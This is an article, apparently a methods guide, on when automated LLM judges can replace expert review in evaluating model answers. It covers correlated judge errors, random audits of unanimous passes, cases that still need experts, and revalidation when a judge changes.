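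In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside testers to validate automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The guide, from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, suggests using automatic evaluation as a baseline or a screen alongside periodic human review. It also warns that deciding to automate can push testers towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. However, the guide excludes assessments of whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level, which is where teams most need advice about experts.

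### Sending experts only the doubtful cases

A common way to save experts' time is to send them only the answers on which judges disagree or a judge is unsure. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a related practice, running at least two models on the same output, because differences between their scores can reveal problems without immediate human review. Google also tells developers to compare judges with experts, using measures that correct for chance.

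Afrasyab's data allow a small test of the rule, because four judges and two independent clinicians graded the same 50 replies.

| Judges that passed the reply | Replies | Rejected by the stricter clinician | Rejected by the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One, two or three | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| All four | 31 | 8 | 5 |

Under the rule, experts would read only the 13 replies in the middle row. They would find 10 of the replies that the stricter clinician rejected, but miss 8 that all four judges passed. By the more lenient clinician's standard, they would find 4 and miss 5. The rule is efficient because many of the 13 replies are bad, but it misses about half of the errors that the judges didn't catch unanimously. The sample is small, and the messages that broke off mid-word may have made the stricter clinician harsher.

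The judges also agreed with each other most where they differed most from the clinicians. When a message lacked necessary information, the judges were unanimous on 88% of replies, and their pass rate was 27 points above the human consensus. When a message was still answerable, they were unanimous on 65% of replies, and their pass rate was 14 points above the consensus. Afrasyab classified the messages and also contributed ratings to the consensus.

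Pooling the four judges' verdicts did not make them more valid. Agreement with the stricter clinician (kappa) was 0.30 when at least two judges had to pass a reply, 0.39 when three had to, and 0.56 when all four had to, but Grok 4.3 alone reached 0.55. With the more lenient clinician, no pooled rule did better than Grok's 0.45. Afrasyab calls this comparison exploratory, and the intervals overlap heavily. A panel can still make a ranking less dependent on one judge's quirks, as it did for GPT-5.5.

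If experts review only the verdicts a judge is least confident about, they can miss many of its errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. On 406 yes-or-no verdicts about health answers from HealthBench, Jev disagreed with the physicians' majority 92 times. Their figures imply that experts who reviewed the least confident third of the verdicts would see 55 of those errors, compared with about 31 in a random third. They would not see the other 37, which make up about one in seven of the remaining verdicts.

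### Why judges agree on wrong answers

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Answer A in the leaf example repeats a common misconception about the red pigment. Three judges trained on similar texts could all pass it, so nothing would flag it for the plant physiologist.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges share errors. They used pairs of chat answers for which a trusted label already identified the better one. From the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges, they calculated an effective number of independent judges:

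effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another on one dataset, so averaging their verdicts reduces random error as much as averaging the verdicts of 1.88 independent judges would. On a second dataset, about safety, the equivalent was 1.96 independent judges. These figures do not mean that any two of the judges would do as well as all six.

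Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs in the first dataset. Their majority verdict was wrong on 6.7% of pairs, compared with about 2% if their errors had been independent.

The correlations also give a rough estimate of how many errors a second judge would expose. Suppose the first judge is right 92% of the time. A second frontier judge of the same accuracy, with errors as correlated as those of the three judges from different companies, would disagree with it on about 6% of pairs and expose about 40% of its errors. A weaker open-weight judge that is right 66% of the time has less correlated errors (0.07), so it would expose about 55%. But it would disagree on about 35% of pairs, so experts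 would have more than five times as many pairs to review.

The exact figures may not carry over to scientific answers, because they come from general preference data and the strongest judges made only about 30 errors each on 400 pairs. On a set of coding answers, the same six judges were equivalent to 2.27 independent judges, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to preference data.

In a study of medical answers, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 HealthBench errors on which Jev's probabilities were most extreme, six in each direction, and checked whether three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek made the same errors. The three judges repeated the error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if the errors were unrelated. All four judges therefore agreed on at least eight of the 12 errors, and sending experts only the cases with disagreement or low confidence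 would have missed those eight. Ambiguous cases probably don't explain the errors, because the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12, although a unanimous panel could be as small as two. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the error in 32 of 36 verdicts.

Errors this confident are extreme cases. Across all 92 of Jev's HealthBench errors, the LLM judges repeated 56%, compared with 28% expected. They also shared fewer errors with Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type. They repeated its most confident HealthBench errors in 16 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 9 expected. Thirteen of those 16 were on criteria that the Decider had wrongly marked as met, so a team should pay particular attention to the criteria its judges mark as met.

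On seven other sets of ratings, mostly of essays and conversations, the LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with an expected 50%. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 errors that had several ratings.

### Splitting a review budget

Experts who review only the answers on which the judges disagree or have low confidence will miss errors that all the judges make confidently. To estimate how many such errors there are, experts also have to read a random sample of the answers that every judge passed.

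In an invented example, three judges grade 2,000 botany answers for a school website. All three pass 1,500 answers, all three fail 200, and they disagree on the other 300. The team drops the 200 failed answers and can pay for experts to review 300 of the rest. It doesn't know that 120 of the disputed answers (40%) and 90 of the unanimous passes (6%) are wrong. The table shows the expected results if the team publishes every remaining answer that the experts don't reject.

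| Split answers reviewed | Unanimous passes audited | Errors found in split answers | Errors found by the audit | Errors published | Team's estimate of errors among the 1,500 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 90 | none |
| 200 | 100 | 80 | 6 | 124 | about 40–190 |
| 100 | 200 | 40 | 12 | 158 | about 50–150 |
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 18 | 192 | about 60–140 |

The audit is an inefficient way to find errors, since experts who review 100 answers find 40 errors among the split answers but only 6 among the unanimous passes. Without an audit, though, the team would remove 120 errors and not know that 90 remained. If the team wanted fewer than, say, 2% of the unanimous passes to be wrong, finding 6 errors in an audit of 100 shows that they aren't safe to publish unread.

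The team can also withhold the split answers that nobody has reviewed. With 200 reviews of split answers and 100 audits, it would then publish 84 errors, fewer than if it had spent the whole budget on split answers. It would also withhold about 60 sound answers, which seems worthwhile for a school website.

If experts audit 100 answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 45 errors among the 1,500. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error. If one answer in 200 contained dangerous advice, an audit of 100 would miss the problem about 60% of the time, so experts need to review every answer that could seriously hurt somebody.

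A few details decide whether the audit is worth its cost:

- A program should pick the answers at random within each system and topic, so that a weak area can't escape by chance.
- Experts should read audited and flagged answers in one mixed batch, without the judges' verdicts.
- Two experts should grade some of the same answers. In Afrasyab's study, the estimated error rate among unanimous passes would have been 26% with one clinician and 16% with the other.
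- If the judges also reject answers automatically, the audit should include some unanimous fails. Both clinicians rejected all six replies that Afrasyab's judges had unanimously failed, but six are too few to justify skipping this check.

### Where the evidence favours keeping experts

Some kinds of answer need more expert review than an audit provides, at least until a judge has passed a test on that kind.

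**Experts still need to review answers in which an omission could cause harm.** The judges that Fox and colleagues tested missed most planted omissions, and those that DeLucia and colleagues tested would have saved clinicians almost no reading. A newer judge may do better, but a team has to test it before relying on it.

Experts should still review answers to questions that specialists disagree about. Chen and colleagues found that automatic judges often overlook a missing hedge, so an answer that presents one side of a dispute as settled could pass every judge. At least two experts should read each of these answers, since they may disagree too.

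Experts must still review answers on topics where the judge has not yet been compared with experts. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with physicians varied widely between medical tasks, so good agreement in one part of a field is weak evidence of good agreement in another.

**Experts must still review answers when a team is comparing human and machine work.** The untuned judge in *LitReview Arena* ranked human drafts far lower than experts did, and Gemini made more large scoring errors on students' mathematics solutions than on machine-written ones. Without expert review, the team risks concluding that the worse group of answers is the better one.

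**The judge can't open the source.** Closed sources were common in the climate benchmark. A judge can only guess whether a closed source supports a claim, but an expert with access to the journal can check.

### When the experts are less reliable

Automatic judges' verdicts are sometimes better than humans'. In one dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch used, dialogue researchers had to say whether a response made good use of a given fact. Three conversations came with no fact, yet the researchers marked the criterion as met for all 18 responses, unanimously for 17. Jev marked it as unmet for 16, and each LLM judge did so for 12 or 13. The study had to count these "unmet" verdicts as errors, although they followed the written criterion more closely than the researchers' verdicts did.

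In another dataset, two of three crowd workers gave top marks for factual accuracy to an answer stating that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. All three LLM judges caught the mistake. Crowd workers aren't experts, but experts also get tired, overlook omissions and may favour a style they know, as the climate specialists may have done with Gemini's. A judge that checks the same explicit rule 2,000 times can apply it more evenly than a rotating group of reviewers.

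Some disagreements come from an unwritten rule. On a scale of 1 to 5, Jev and the LLM judges scored English learners' essays much lower than trained raters had. Raising all of a judge's scores by one level increased its exact agreement with the raters from 13–30% to 47–60%, compared with 51% between raters. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift using the same essays they tested it on, so the gain may be overstated. They suggest that the raters had learned to compare each essay with other learners' work, while the judges applied the scale literally. If so, adding this convention to the rubric would help more than having experts regrade the essays.

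When an audit turns up a disagreement, a second expert should see both verdicts, the criterion and the source, but not which verdict came from the judge. If the judge was right, the team corrects the expert's label. If both verdicts are reasonable readings of the criterion, the experts need to rewrite the criterion. When these reviews repeatedly find that judges were right about an explicit rule, experts can review fewer answers graded on that rule and spend the time on answers that require knowledge the rubric doesn't contain.

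### When to validate again

A new version of the judge needs a new test, even if its maker describes it as an improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive MiniMax releases on general datasets of paired answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between adjacent releases, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A larger model isn't reliably better either. Going from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 32-billion one raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one dataset but lowered it from 78% to 77% on another.

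A hosted model can also change without a new name. Most of the model names that Rao and Callison-Burch used did not fix a version, so the same request may return a different verdict later. Verdicts also vary randomly between runs. When they ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on 71. A team should run the judge twice on a fixed set of labelled answers to learn how much it normally varies, then repeat the test on a schedule.

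Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a group of judges on about 100 labelled items, and checking again whenever the judges or the task change. A hundred items will reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If a judge is right on 90 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. Comparing the old and new judges on the same answers can detect smaller changes. Only answers on which their verdicts differ can show which judge is better, so experts can label those first. They should also label a random sample of the rest, because both judges may be wrong about the same answers.

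Some faulty judges can be screened out before any expert is involved. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges for an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, favouritism towards related models, and local judges whose scores differed from those of two commercial ones. These checks can eliminate a broken judge with little effort, but a judge that shares the commercial judges' mistakes would pass the last check. The researchers acknowledge that only independent expert grading can show whether the scores are right. No dental hygiene expert has yet graded the coach's answers.

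A team needs new expert labels when it evaluates a new system or moves to a new field, as it does when correcting an average. A new field may also change what counts as a serious error. If the team replaces the judge while tracking a model, it should use the new judge to regrade answers from the model's earlier versions. Otherwise, the change of judge can look like progress in the model.
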